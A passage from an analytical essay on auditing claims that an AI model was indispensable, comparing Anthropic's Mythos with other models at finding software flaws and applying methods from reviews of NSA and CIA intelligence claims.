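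Anthropic also compared Mythos with its own older models. In the most striking comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit for the web browser Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos wrote 181 when the experiment was repeated. But the flaws being exploited were ones that Opus 4.6 had found. The comparison supports the claim that Mythos was much better at attacking known flaws, and if anything it counts against the claim that finding flaws in Firefox required Mythos.

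A second comparison comes closer to testing discovery. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects. The two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, while Mythos produced 595. Mythos also took full control of ten programs, and neither older model took full control of any. This is good evidence of progress, although the test gave each model the same number of runs, not the same budget, and a crash is not always a security flaw.

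For the OpenBSD flaw, the obvious experiment would be to give Opus 4.6 the same set-up and the same $20,000. Carlini and colleagues' account of the search doesn't include that experiment, so outsiders tried smaller ones.

### Two flaws, retested

The first came from AISLE, a company that sells a rival system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, explained how outside data reached it, and asked them to assess it. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). On the OpenBSD flaw, one model recovered the full explanation and another part of it, although the prompt had pointed to the operation that goes wrong.

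This study gave the models hints, so their failures are stronger evidence than their successes. A model that fails with help would almost certainly have failed without it, so on this evidence most of the eight would have been poor substitutes for Mythos on the OpenBSD flaw. Those that succeeded might still have failed if they had needed to search hundreds of files. Fort acknowledges that the experiment does not show that these models could find the flaws by themselves, but claims that a good system can narrow the search before the model looks.

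After a reader noticed that one of the models also reported the FreeBSD flaw in repaired code, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Such a report was therefore only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was really there, which is little help to someone with thousands of functions to check. (The false positive rate on ordinary code may be lower, because a repaired function still looks a lot like the faulty one.)

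*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the code-scanning company Semgrep, reports a rerun with far fewer hints. Semgrep tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus eight times each. In one experiment the models received the whole file containing the flaw and a simple request to find a vulnerability, and in the other they received only the faulty function.

| Test | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
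|---|---|---|
| Fort: one function, with hints | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| Semgrep: one function | The three leading models recognised it in all 24 runs | Opus 4.6 and Qwen each explained it fully in 1 of 8 runs |
| Semgrep: whole file, right function as main finding | 2 of 40 runs | 1 of 40 runs |
| Semgrep: whole file, right function mentioned at all | 10 of 40 runs | 11 of 40 runs |

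Semgrep concluded that none of the models could find either flaw without extremely revealing hints. This seems about right for the OpenBSD flaw. Opus 4.6 missed it in all eight whole-file runs, and DeepSeek, when given the single function, at least once described the flaw correctly but then concluded that the code was safe.

Semgrep's summary is harsher than its results for the FreeBSD flaw. The leading models recognised the nature of the flaw every time they saw the function. Even with the whole file, Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven of eight runs, but it reported something else first, so Semgrep didn't count those runs as correct. An engineer who read the whole answer would have had a good chance of noticing the flaw. Whether that counts as finding it depends on how many wrong answers the engineer is willing to read.

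Semgrep's rerun also has too few trials to rule out an occasional success. It did not include Mythos, so nobody outside Anthropic knows how often Mythos would have passed the same test. If Mythos finds the OpenBSD flaw once in 50 runs on that file, eight failures by Opus 4.6 are little evidence of a difference between the two models.

AISLE's next experiment addressed some of the objections to its first. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a deliberately simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model, which writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times. Fort tested six models, three times each, on the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-20b, a small open-weight model, had reported the flaw in repaired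 code in all three runs of the earlier experiment, but did so in none of its three runs with the scanner.

Semgrep and AISLE both ran whole-file tests of GPT-5.4 on the FreeBSD flaw. In Semgrep's test, the model reported the right function as its main finding in two of eight runs. In AISLE's, it found the flaw in all three runs. The samples are tiny and the scoring rules differ, but the software around the model probably explains part of the gap. AISLE's prompts also favoured the broad class of errors that includes the FreeBSD flaw. This was a mild hint, but a competent team could have written it in March without knowing about the flaw.

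Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and Fort examined the 30 or 40 that ranked highest. Some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and another that had apparently been in the code for 26 years. All the weekend's experiments cost under $100 in model fees. This is good evidence that cheap models can find previously unknown flaws in a large system, but weaker evidence that they would have found Mythos's flaw, because a report of that flaw would also have had to rank high enough for someone to read it. Fort does not report that any model rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

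Vidoc Security's *we reproduced anthropics mythos findings with public models* goes further and concludes that public models already have the capabilities Anthropic cites. But its summary describes reproducing the findings "or at least" getting "meaningful traction" on them, and partial progress toward a finding would not have been enough to get the flaw repaired.

Another model could probably have found the FreeBSD flaw, but perhaps only Mythos could have found the OpenBSD one. Neither result settles whether the flaws would have been found without Mythos, since both were still there in 2026 even though AISLE had been running its system on other projects since mid-2025.

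### curl and the order of testing

The best evidence from a real project comes from curl, a program and software library for transferring data that has more than 20 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, gives an account of the first Mythos scan in daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Stenberg never received direct access to Mythos, but someone who had it scanned curl's code and supplied a report on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged that three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI's review counts all four as false positives.)

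By contrast, Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating 89% of the time. Five reports are too few for a reliable comparison, but maintainers may judge reports more strictly than contractors do. An auditor should prefer the maintainers' verdict because they know what the code is meant to do.

Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was better or more advanced at finding flaws than earlier tools. Those tools, mainly from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. But this result is limited evidence against Mythos. Because curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, a low count there doesn't predict a low count elsewhere. Stenberg also points out that Mythos was used after the other tools had removed the easier flaws.

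The heavy checking can't be the whole explanation, though, because curl still had plenty of flaws. The scan prompted a lot of research, and on 24 June the project released fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, its highest number ever. SecurityWeek reported that four were medium severity and 14 were low. According to AISLE (2026), its own system found six of them, while researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. One of AISLE's six had been in curl since 2001, so it was there when Mythos scanned the code in May.

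| Date in 2026 | Scan of curl | Vulnerabilities the maintainers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before May | AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security | Probably a dozen or more |
| May | Mythos | 1 |
| May to June | Many researchers, including AISLE | 18, including the one from Mythos |
| Late August | Mythos and Codex Security, then AISLE | 0 from Mythos and Codex Security, then 6 from AISLE |
| October | Many researchers, including AISLE | 22 |
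| November | Anthropic's OSS-Scanner | 5 of 45 reported |

The August comparison is the cleanest. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote publicly that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's tool had an empty list of findings. AISLE then filed 29 reports, and curl's team published six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort (2026) emphasises in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the baseline was public before AISLE's results existed and that curl's own team decided which reports were valid.

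This is evidence against the claim that only Mythos could do such work, but it doesn't show that AISLE's system is better in general. Nobody has published what each side spent. Stenberg's post named only "Mythos", which by August could have meant either Mythos Preview or its successor. AISLE also had about a year's experience with curl, and *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits AISLE's 35 published vulnerabilities partly to "a team of skilled humans".

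The order of testing also favors the tool that runs last. The flaws that earlier tools found have already been fixed, so anything a later tool finds is something they missed. In May, Mythos found a flaw that AISLE's earlier scans had missed, and AISLE then found six that Mythos had missed. A fair test would run every tool on the same frozen copy of the code, with the same budget and without access to the others' results. For each tool, the testers could then count the flaws that only that tool found. Old versions of curl can no longer be used to do this properly, because the published fixes may be in newer models' training data.

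No scan so far has found every flaw. In October, after all of this checking, Stenberg announced another 22 vulnerabilities, including the first of high severity since 2023 (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). In November, a free scanning service from Anthropic reported 45 more. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four, including one that recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't officially name the model behind the service, so this result isn't evidence for or against Mythos.

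### The software around the model

In August, Semgrep tested Mythos itself on one class of flaw, in which a web application fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the record they request (*We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, 2026). Mythos found 20 of the 144 known examples in four codebases, a recall of 13.9%, which ranked 15th of 17 configurations. Of the flaws it reported, 80% were real. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, did slightly better on both measures for $4.29 a run, and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2% of the flaws.

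This result does not by itself refute the claim that Mythos was indispensable for finding this class of flaw, because Mythos was not tested in the same way as the others. It was available only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method. The surrounding software can greatly affect the results. When Semgrep ran another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in three set-ups, the best found 6.5 times as many of the flaws as the worst, and in one of them the model did worse than Mythos. A company can therefore wrongly blame Mythos for a failure or wrongly credit it with a discovery.

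Opus 5 also did not exist in April, so it can't show that Anthropic's partners would have found their flaws without Mythos in the spring. It is a sensible comparison for someone choosing a tool today.

### Firefox, and what the money did

The most impressive results for Mythos come from organisations with large codebases. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them. Without Mythos, it could have fixed anywhere from 152 flaws, if nothing else would have found any of the 271, to all 423.

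Mozilla could probably have found some of the 271 flaws with Opus 4.6, which had already found 112 in Firefox, all of them real according to Carlini and colleagues. But Mythos found the 271 in code that Opus 4.6 had already searched, at least in part, which is a reason to doubt that the older model would have found them all. Mozilla also judged Mythos to be as good as elite security researchers, though it noted that Mythos found no entirely new kinds of flaw. To estimate how many the older model would have found, someone would have to run it on the same version of Firefox with April's budget and count how many of the 271 it finds.

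Epoch AI looked for the same effect across 21 organisations that had used Mythos. They published 142% more high-severity and critical flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The timing suggests that Mythos was responsible, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits with the release, so these organisations were searching much harder than before. They would also have found more flaws than usual if they had received the same sum to spend on an older model.

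Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Comparing the 21 organisations with similar ones that had no access to Mythos would help, especially if some of those had increased their spending on other models in the same months. The organisations' own statements don't separate the two explanations either. For example, Amazon's cloud division reported that Mythos was better than previous models and helped it identify further improvements in some of its best-tested code. This is relevant evidence from a demanding user, but it doesn't include the budget or the number of flaws found.

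Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it reports fewer false positives and better judges which flaws are serious. That could make a large difference to a team with few people to read reports. An auditor would then need to ask whether the team could have read through an older model's longer, less reliable list by the deadline.

### Where the case for Mythos is strongest

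The evidence that Mythos was ahead of other models is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Defenders use exploits too, since a working attack proves that a reported flaw is real. By May, Anthropic itself was emphasizing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's greatest concern in internal testing was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

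Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap slightly, but other results also suggest that Mythos Preview was ahead of other models. In a simulated network attack by the UK's AI Security Institute, it reached the end in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. XBOW, a security company with early access, found Mythos substantially better than earlier models at spotting likely flaws when given the source code, but thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 would suit most users better.

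Some early comparisons found little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5, partly because of a mix-up over versions. Testers had received two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one from before release and the stronger one that Anthropic's partners used from April. The early version scored very close to GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. Several older benchmarks were also too easy to separate the models, which both scored near the maximum. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field where performance "was already rapidly improving", which seems true of the index as well.

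A seven-month lead can also be read as acceleration. If progress had continued on the earlier trend, other models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026, with an uncertainty range of July 2026 to May 2027. A defender who needed a working exploit in April to prove that a flaw was dangerous can reasonably claim to have needed Mythos, if human experts could not have written one in time. The claim would be much weaker for work due in December.

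## Tracing other sources of the same result

An auditor cannot rerun some successes. Once police have arrested a plotter, or defenders have stopped an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026, the situation no longer exists and everyone involved knows the answer. The auditor then has to search the records for an alternative source, meaning another person, tool or record that held the same result or would have produced it in time.

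The most developed examples come from intelligence oversight. Spy agencies often defend a disputed power by listing attacks they say it stopped, and several official reviewers have gone through the agencies' files to check these claims.

### Working from the records

Suppose a walker goes missing on a mountain. A rescue team photographs the area with a drone, an AI model searches the photographs, and rescuers reach the walker alive. The company that makes the software announces that AI found her. The team's log reads:

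| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sunday 19:00 | Her sister reports her missing and says she meant to walk round the lake |
| Sunday 21:40 | The phone company traces her phone to a mast on the far side of the summit |
| Monday 06:30 | The drone starts taking photographs |
| Monday 07:50 | A farmer phones to say he heard a whistle from a gully at dusk |
| Monday 08:05 | Four rescuers leave for the gully |
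| Monday 08:30 | The AI marks a red patch in a photograph of the gully and alerts the controller |
| Monday 09:15 | The rescuers reach her |

The audit has five steps:

1. Fix the outcome and its deadline. If a doctor thinks she would have survived until about noon, the outcome is that rescuers reached her by noon.
2. Date every step from records made at the time, including when a person read the AI's output and when anyone acted on it.
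3. List what people already knew before the AI's output arrived. This includes facts that nobody had put together, such as the phone mast.
4. List the other channels open at the time. Here they are the farmer's call, the four rescuers and perhaps a helicopter booked for ten o'clock.
5. Ask whether any of these channels would have delivered the outcome by the deadline.

The four rescuers were already on their way to the right gully, and they would have had almost three hours to search it. The AI may have accelerated their search, but they almost certainly didn't need the AI.

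The fifth step is to determine what a channel would actually have done. A helicopter that nobody had booked could also have found the walker, but it counts only if someone would have sent for it.

Political scientists also use a method called process tracing to study events they can't repeat. Stephen Van Evera set out its best-known tests in the 1990s, including two he named the hoop test and the smoking-gun test. A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. If the evidence is missing, the claim is false, but finding it proves little. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. Such evidence almost proves the claim, though failing to find it does little to weaken the claim.

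If the AI sent the rescuers to the gully, its alert must have come before they left. It came 25 minutes after they left, so the claim fails the hoop test. If it had come at 07:30, the claim would have passed, but the rescuers might still have gone because of the farmer. A smoking gun would be a recorded radio message telling rescuers at the lake to turn round because the AI had detected something red in the gully.

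A hoop test is more informative when a claim fails it, and a smoking-gun test is more informative when a claim passes it. Suppose an auditor initially gives a claim a 50% chance of being true. For the hoop test, say the evidence is certain to exist if the claim is true and 80% likely to exist if it is false. Passing raises the probability only to 56%, while failing reduces it to zero. For the smoking-gun test, say the evidence would turn up 20% of the time if the claim is true and 1% of the time if it is false. Finding it raises the probability to 95%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 45%.

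Before relying on a gap of 25 minutes, the auditor should check that the clocks were set to the same time. If the software's maker is in Germany and the mountain is in Scotland, the alert may have been logged in German time. An alert logged at 08:30 would then have reached the controller at 07:30 Scottish time, before the farmer phoned.

### Twelve successes attributed to phone records

In June 2013, *The Guardian* used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to reveal that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records included the numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not its contents. The intelligence agencies responded with a list of 54 counterterrorism cases in which either this programme or another that collects the contents of foreigners' communications had "contributed to a success story".

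The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch agency, examined the list of 54 cases in a January 2014 report, which the digital rights group EFF (2014) published with other court exhibits. Only 12 of the cases had involved the phone records. The Board's chairman told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014) that members had received classified briefings and documents and watched a demonstration at the NSA. The Board also let the agencies check the facts in its draft analysis of effectiveness, but did not show them its conclusions at that point.

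The Board began with the other ways to get phone records. The FBI could already get a suspect's records with a subpoena, a court order or a national security letter, which is a demand that doesn't need a judge's approval. These routes were slower, usually revealed only the suspect's direct contacts, and reached back only as far as the phone company's files, which regulations required it to keep for 18 months. The NSA could search five years of records almost instantly and follow a chain of contacts through three links. So if a success had needed bulk collection, the faster searches, the older records or the longer chain of contacts should have mattered in the case. The Board in effect applied this as a hoop test to all 12 cases.

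The best-known was a plot to bomb the New York subway in 2009. On 6 and 7 September the NSA intercepted emails in which someone in the United States asked an al-Qaeda courier about mixing explosives. The FBI used a national security letter to identify the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Zazi learned he was being watched and abandoned the plan. The bulk records contributed one concrete result, a phone number belonging to an accomplice, Adis Medunjanin. But the FBI already knew about Medunjanin from other sources, and it didn't arrest him until January 2010, so the speed of the search didn't matter either.

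In two other publicised cases, an early plan to bomb the New York Stock Exchange and the investigation of David Headley, who helped to organise the 2008 Mumbai attacks, the NSA's leads only matched what the FBI had found independently. The Board's report sorts the value of the programme into seven overlapping kinds:

| What the phone records did | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Suggested that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
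| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helped to rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

The Board concluded that the programme had not made a concrete difference to the outcome of any investigation involving a threat to the United States.

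The arguable exception among the 12 cases was that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego resident, though even this case may have been weaker than it looked. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that an unidentified San Diego number was indirectly linked to a number in Somalia used by the terrorist group Al Shabaab. The San Diego number was Moalin's, and in 2013 he and three others were convicted of sending the group money. The tip clearly started the investigation. But the number had already come up in other open FBI investigations, and the FBI had investigated Moalin himself some years earlier, so the Board thought agents might well have found him anyway. It admitted that conventional methods might have been slower or less likely to find the link. In 2020 a federal appeals court that had read the classified record ruled that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at Moalin's trial, and said that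 officials' public statements had created a different impression.

### Could have, would have

In the Moalin case, the Board was guessing what the FBI would have done, and hindsight can distort such guesses. Once an investigator knows which phone number matters, every way of finding it seems easier than it would have been at the time.

The problem is clearest in the argument over the September 11 attacks. In early 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers, made calls from San Diego to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. The NSA listened to the calls but didn't know where he was calling from, and officials argued that with bulk phone records it would have known. The Board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number and could have asked US phone companies for any calls to or from it.

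That is true, but the government didn't ask. The Board's reply shows that finding Mihdhar did not require collecting everyone's records, which the Board needed to know to decide whether the programme should continue. It doesn't show that anyone would have found him without the programme. But the CIA already knew that Mihdhar had a US visa and didn't tell the FBI, so it is also doubtful that officials would have acted on a San Diego phone number.

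The Board voted three to two, on party lines, to end the programme, according to *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board on Reforms* (2015), the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of a hearing on the Board's report. Both dissenters objected to how the majority had measured value.

Rachel Brand considered benefits over a longer period. She thought the main one was that the records would be available immediately if a large plot emerged, so she gave little weight to the lack of a past success. The majority answered that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot or of the failed attacks on a Christmas Day flight and in Times Square. Three misses are weak evidence, though, because a programme with a one-in-five chance of exposing any given plot would miss three in a row about half the time. Brand's argument is a reasonable one for keeping a tool, but it can't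 support a claim that the tool was needed for a past outcome.

Elisebeth Collins Cook thought the majority had given too little weight to triage, to checking other intelligence and to "peace of mind". She has a point about checking, because an agency may refuse to act on one source until a second confirms it. The confirmation is then needed even though the information is not new. An auditor can look for this in the files, for example in a surveillance request that a supervisor rejected before the confirmation arrived and approved afterwards. The Board found no case in which the phone records had changed the outcome in this way. Cook agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy.

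The five cases of reassurance also depend on how complete the records were. At the Senate hearing, Richard Blumenthal said the NSA had perhaps collected only 30% of calls. If so, finding no US contacts in the database was weak evidence that a suspect had none. But the low figure slightly supports Brand's argument, since a fuller database might have produced more.

### Fifteen reports from the successor programme

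In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection and replaced it with a system in which the phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested the ones it wanted. The Board reviewed this system in 2020. Setzer (2020) reported in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail* that it had led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI unique information. After receiving one, the FBI vetted a person and took no further action. The other concerned a phone number that US authorities already knew, and led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA had suspended the programme in early 2019 because it had trouble complying with the programme's rules.

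The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board attributes part of the poor yield to changes in technology since the original programme. A verdict on a surveillance tool can therefore go out of date, as can a verdict on an AI model.

Counting unique reports is a good way to start an audit because it requires little guesswork. If the FBI already had the information from another source, it did not need the report to learn it. But the two unique reports were not necessarily indispensable, because someone else might have supplied the same information a week later.

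### Twenty claims about interrogation

The US Senate's intelligence committee used the same method on explicit claims of indispensability. After 2001 the CIA used coercive techniques on prisoners, including waterboarding and long sleep deprivation. It told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress that these techniques had produced intelligence that was "otherwise unavailable". The committee picked 20 of the successes the CIA had cited most often and most prominently. Its staff then used the CIA's own cables and documents to work out who had known what, and when.

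In the summary of its study, published in December 2014, the committee concluded that all 20 claims were wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases the success was unrelated to anything a prisoner had said during or after the coercion. In the others, the government already had the information from another source, or the prisoner had given it before the coercion began.

One of the 20 was the capture of José Padilla, an American suspected of planning to set off a radioactive bomb. The CIA had credited its techniques with obtaining the lead from a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. But Abu Zubaydah described Padilla to FBI agents in April 2002, and the CIA didn't begin its approved programme of coercion on him until August, so the claim seems to fail the simplest hoop test. In its written reply, the CIA conceded that it had misdescribed the case, but pointed out that by April Abu Zubaydah had already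 been deprived of sleep, which later became one of the approved techniques. The result of comparing dates therefore depends on whether the claim being tested is about the approved programme or about any use of its techniques.

The dispute over Osama bin Laden's courier was harder to settle. The committee found that by 2002 the CIA had collected a good deal about the courier from sources other than its own prisoners, including a phone number, and that the most accurate account came from a prisoner whom the CIA had not yet coerced. The CIA replied that nothing in the early reports set the courier apart from many other al-Qaeda associates, and that it learned of his importance from prisoners it had coerced. The CIA was partly right, because a name in a file is an alternative source only if someone would have recognised its importance in time. An auditor should therefore look for the first email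 or order in which anyone treated the name as important.

The CIA accepted that some of its claims had been inaccurate, but maintained that coerced prisoners had provided intelligence that helped stop attacks and save lives. Its director, John Brennan, said it was unknowable whether the coercion had caused them to provide it. If he was right, the committee could not be sure that the intelligence would have come anyway, but the CIA also had no basis for claiming that it was otherwise unavailable.

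The CIA also defended a wider claim than the committee had tested. Evidence that questioning prisoners was useful doesn't show that coercing them was, just as evidence that an AI model was useful doesn't show that it needed fewer safeguards.

Critics, including the committee's Republican members, objected that the staff had not interviewed the CIA officers involved. The missing interviews matter most in cases like the courier's, where the question is what officers had noticed, because documents are a poor record of that. They matter less in Padilla's case because the cables are dated.

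### The review that mostly upheld the claims

In 2016 the British government asked David Anderson, a barrister and independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, to examine four bulk powers that its spy agencies wanted Parliament to confirm. *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016) describes how a security-cleared team studied about 60 detailed cases and the agencies' internal documents, and questioned about 85 officials, partly about whether other methods would have worked. The campaign group Liberty (2021) notes that Anderson delivered the report two months after the government published its terms of reference.

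In the *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), Anderson, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, found a proven case for three powers, which were intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring records about them and holding large sets of personal data. The case for the fourth, hacking equipment in bulk, was "distinct (though not yet proven)", since the agencies had so far carried out only operations that a targeted warrant would cover. According to the summary on the Independent Reviewer's website, other techniques could sometimes have achieved the same ends, but would often have been slower, more resource-intensive, more dangerous, more intrusive or less effective.

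This verdict is very different from the American one, and there seem to be several reasons. One is that the powers differed. The NSA searched its phone records for about 300 starting numbers in 2012, while MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use its bulk communications data in 2015. The British data could cover emails and locations as well as calls. Anderson accepted the Board's finding about the American programme but argued that it didn't apply to the British one.

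But Anderson and the Board also applied different tests. Intelligence usually comes from many sources, so Anderson asked whether a power had made "a significant contribution" to a useful result, and then considered whether less intrusive methods could have achieved it. The Board looked for a concrete difference or unique value. Some of the seven cases in which American phone records had added or confirmed details might have passed Anderson's first test. His findings are good evidence that the powers were useful and often hard to replace, but they don't establish that any particular plot would have succeeded without those powers.

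The agencies chose the cases in both countries. This makes the American result more damaging, because the programme failed on examples its defenders had picked. Sixty successes picked by the agencies are weaker evidence in their favour, because outsiders don't know how many failures they left out. The agencies also supplied, at Anderson's request, the classification of useful outcomes that he used. The agencies' internal documents partly make up for this, to the extent that officials wrote them for one another rather than for a reviewer.

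The American Board's method can also produce a favourable verdict. When the Board reviewed the other programme on the original list of 54, which collects the contents of foreigners' communications, it found that the programme had helped to uncover previously unknown plots. Over a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on that programme.

The public has to take much of this on trust because the files are secret. Anderson published his report without redactions or a secret annex, but readers can't check his summaries against the originals. Reviewers with clearance also depend on the agencies to tell them which files exist. Mistakes can get into a report even when its sources are public. Anderson's report misquotes the Board on its one arguable exception, saying there is "no reason to believe" that the FBI might have found the suspect without the NSA, when the Board had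 said there was reason to believe it.

### Using the method on AI

The five steps need little change for an AI system. Checking each item on a company's list of successes is likely to shorten the list, as it did when the NSA's 54 cases became 12. AI systems also tend to log exactly when they produced an answer, which helps an auditor date it, but the auditor still has to find out when somebody read it.

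Access to the other sources is a bigger problem. The Board could compare the NSA's leads with the FBI's because both agencies belonged to the same government and cooperated with the review. An auditor checking a company's claim can rarely see what a rival laboratory had in draft or what a customer was about to report. Each alternative source the auditor misses makes the AI look more necessary than it was. Hindsight has the opposite effect, because it makes the alternatives the auditor does see look easier than they were. The two errors won't reliably cancel out, so an auditor should list the sources they couldn't inspect as well as the ones they could.

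Explanations are also harder to match across sources than phone numbers, which are either the same or different. An AI's explanation of a fault may overlap with an engineer's hunch without being quite the same. An auditor can usefully compare the two by asking whether the engineer would have done the same thing on the hunch alone.

People and AI systems influence each other. If an engineer's idea on Tuesday came from a conversation with the model on Monday, it is not an independent source of the result. The model's answer can also come from the engineer. If the engineer typed "I think the fault is in the login page, can you check?", the prompt already contained the most important part of the answer, so an auditor should read the prompts as carefully as the answers.

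Finally, an auditor can often rerun parts of an AI case even when the whole can't be repeated. The search for the walker on the mountain can't be repeated, but the drone's photographs still exist. An auditor could give them to volunteers who haven't heard how the search ended, and time how long they take to notice the red patch.

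## Whether someone else would have found it, and when

Records can show that another source already had a result. Often none did, and the auditor has to estimate when one would have. The difference between "only with AI" and "sooner with AI" is largest for results that were already there to be found, such as a mathematical truth or a software flaw. Given enough time, somebody else would probably have found them, so a claim of indispensability without a deadline is nearly always false. It is more useful to estimate how much time the AI saved.

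### How often two people find the same thing

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will put them together, and that the particular genius matters less than people think.

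The sociologist Robert Merton, working with Elinor Barber, examined 264 cases in which people independently made the same discovery, and reported on them in 1961. Most involved two discoverers, but two cases involved nine. About a fifth of the repeat discoveries came within a year of each other, and about a third were ten years or more apart. So even when someone else later makes the same discovery, the first discoverer may have made it available a decade sooner.

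Merton went further and suggested that all discoveries are in principle multiple, including those that seem to have a single author. Many scientists drop a line of work when they see that someone has published it first, and their half-finished versions never reach a list like his. This is plausible, but a list of multiple discoveries can't show how common single ones are, because it leaves them out. The historian Derek de Solla Price offered a simple model in 1963. If 1,000 blindfolded men each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, about 632 apples get picked, 368 of them by only one man. Repeats would be common through chance alone, and about 58% of discoveries would still have just one discoverer.

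### The same flaw, found twice

Security researchers have measured rediscovery more directly, because governments wanted to know whether a flaw they kept secret would stay secret. The two best-known estimates, both from 2017, differ by a factor of about three.

In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected for flaws unknown to the software's makers. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,000 reported flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and estimated that a second party finds 15% to 20% of such flaws within a year.

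The two groups were counting different things. If a foreign spy agency found one of the flaws RAND studied and kept quiet, the flaw didn't count as rediscovered, so RAND's 5.7% is probably too low. Herr and colleagues studied popular programs, some of which paid for reports of flaws, where many people were looking in the same places. Their figure may be too high for an obscure medical device.

Both estimates also predate AI models that can find flaws, and the rate has probably risen since. In spring 2026 Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux developer, wrote that the kernel's security team had begun receiving duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before, from people using slightly different tools. But the August scans of curl are evidence against this, since strong tools missed flaws that another tool found in the same code.

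### Acceleration at a constant rate

The simplest model of rediscovery assumes that the chance of someone else finding the result is the same in every short period. If the rate is λ per year, the chance that someone else finds it within t years is

P(found within t years) = 1 − e^(−λt)

and the expected wait is 1/λ years. At a rate of 0.5 a year, the expected wait is two years. The chance of rediscovery within one year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, and it reaches one half after about 17 months. In this model the acceleration due to the AI is the wait that it made unnecessary. Nobody observes that wait, so the auditor can report only its average and its spread.

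When a result is needed by a deadline, the same formula gives the probability of necessity, which is the chance that nobody else would have delivered it in time. For a deadline of one year and a rate of 0.5 per year, that chance is 61%.

If a result provides a steady benefit, finding it early adds that benefit for as long as people would otherwise have waited for the result. The table compares several rates of discovery for a result that stays useful for ten years. The first row comes from AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years and warns of likely biases.

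| Rate of discovery by others | Chance within a year | Expected wait | Years of benefit gained, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
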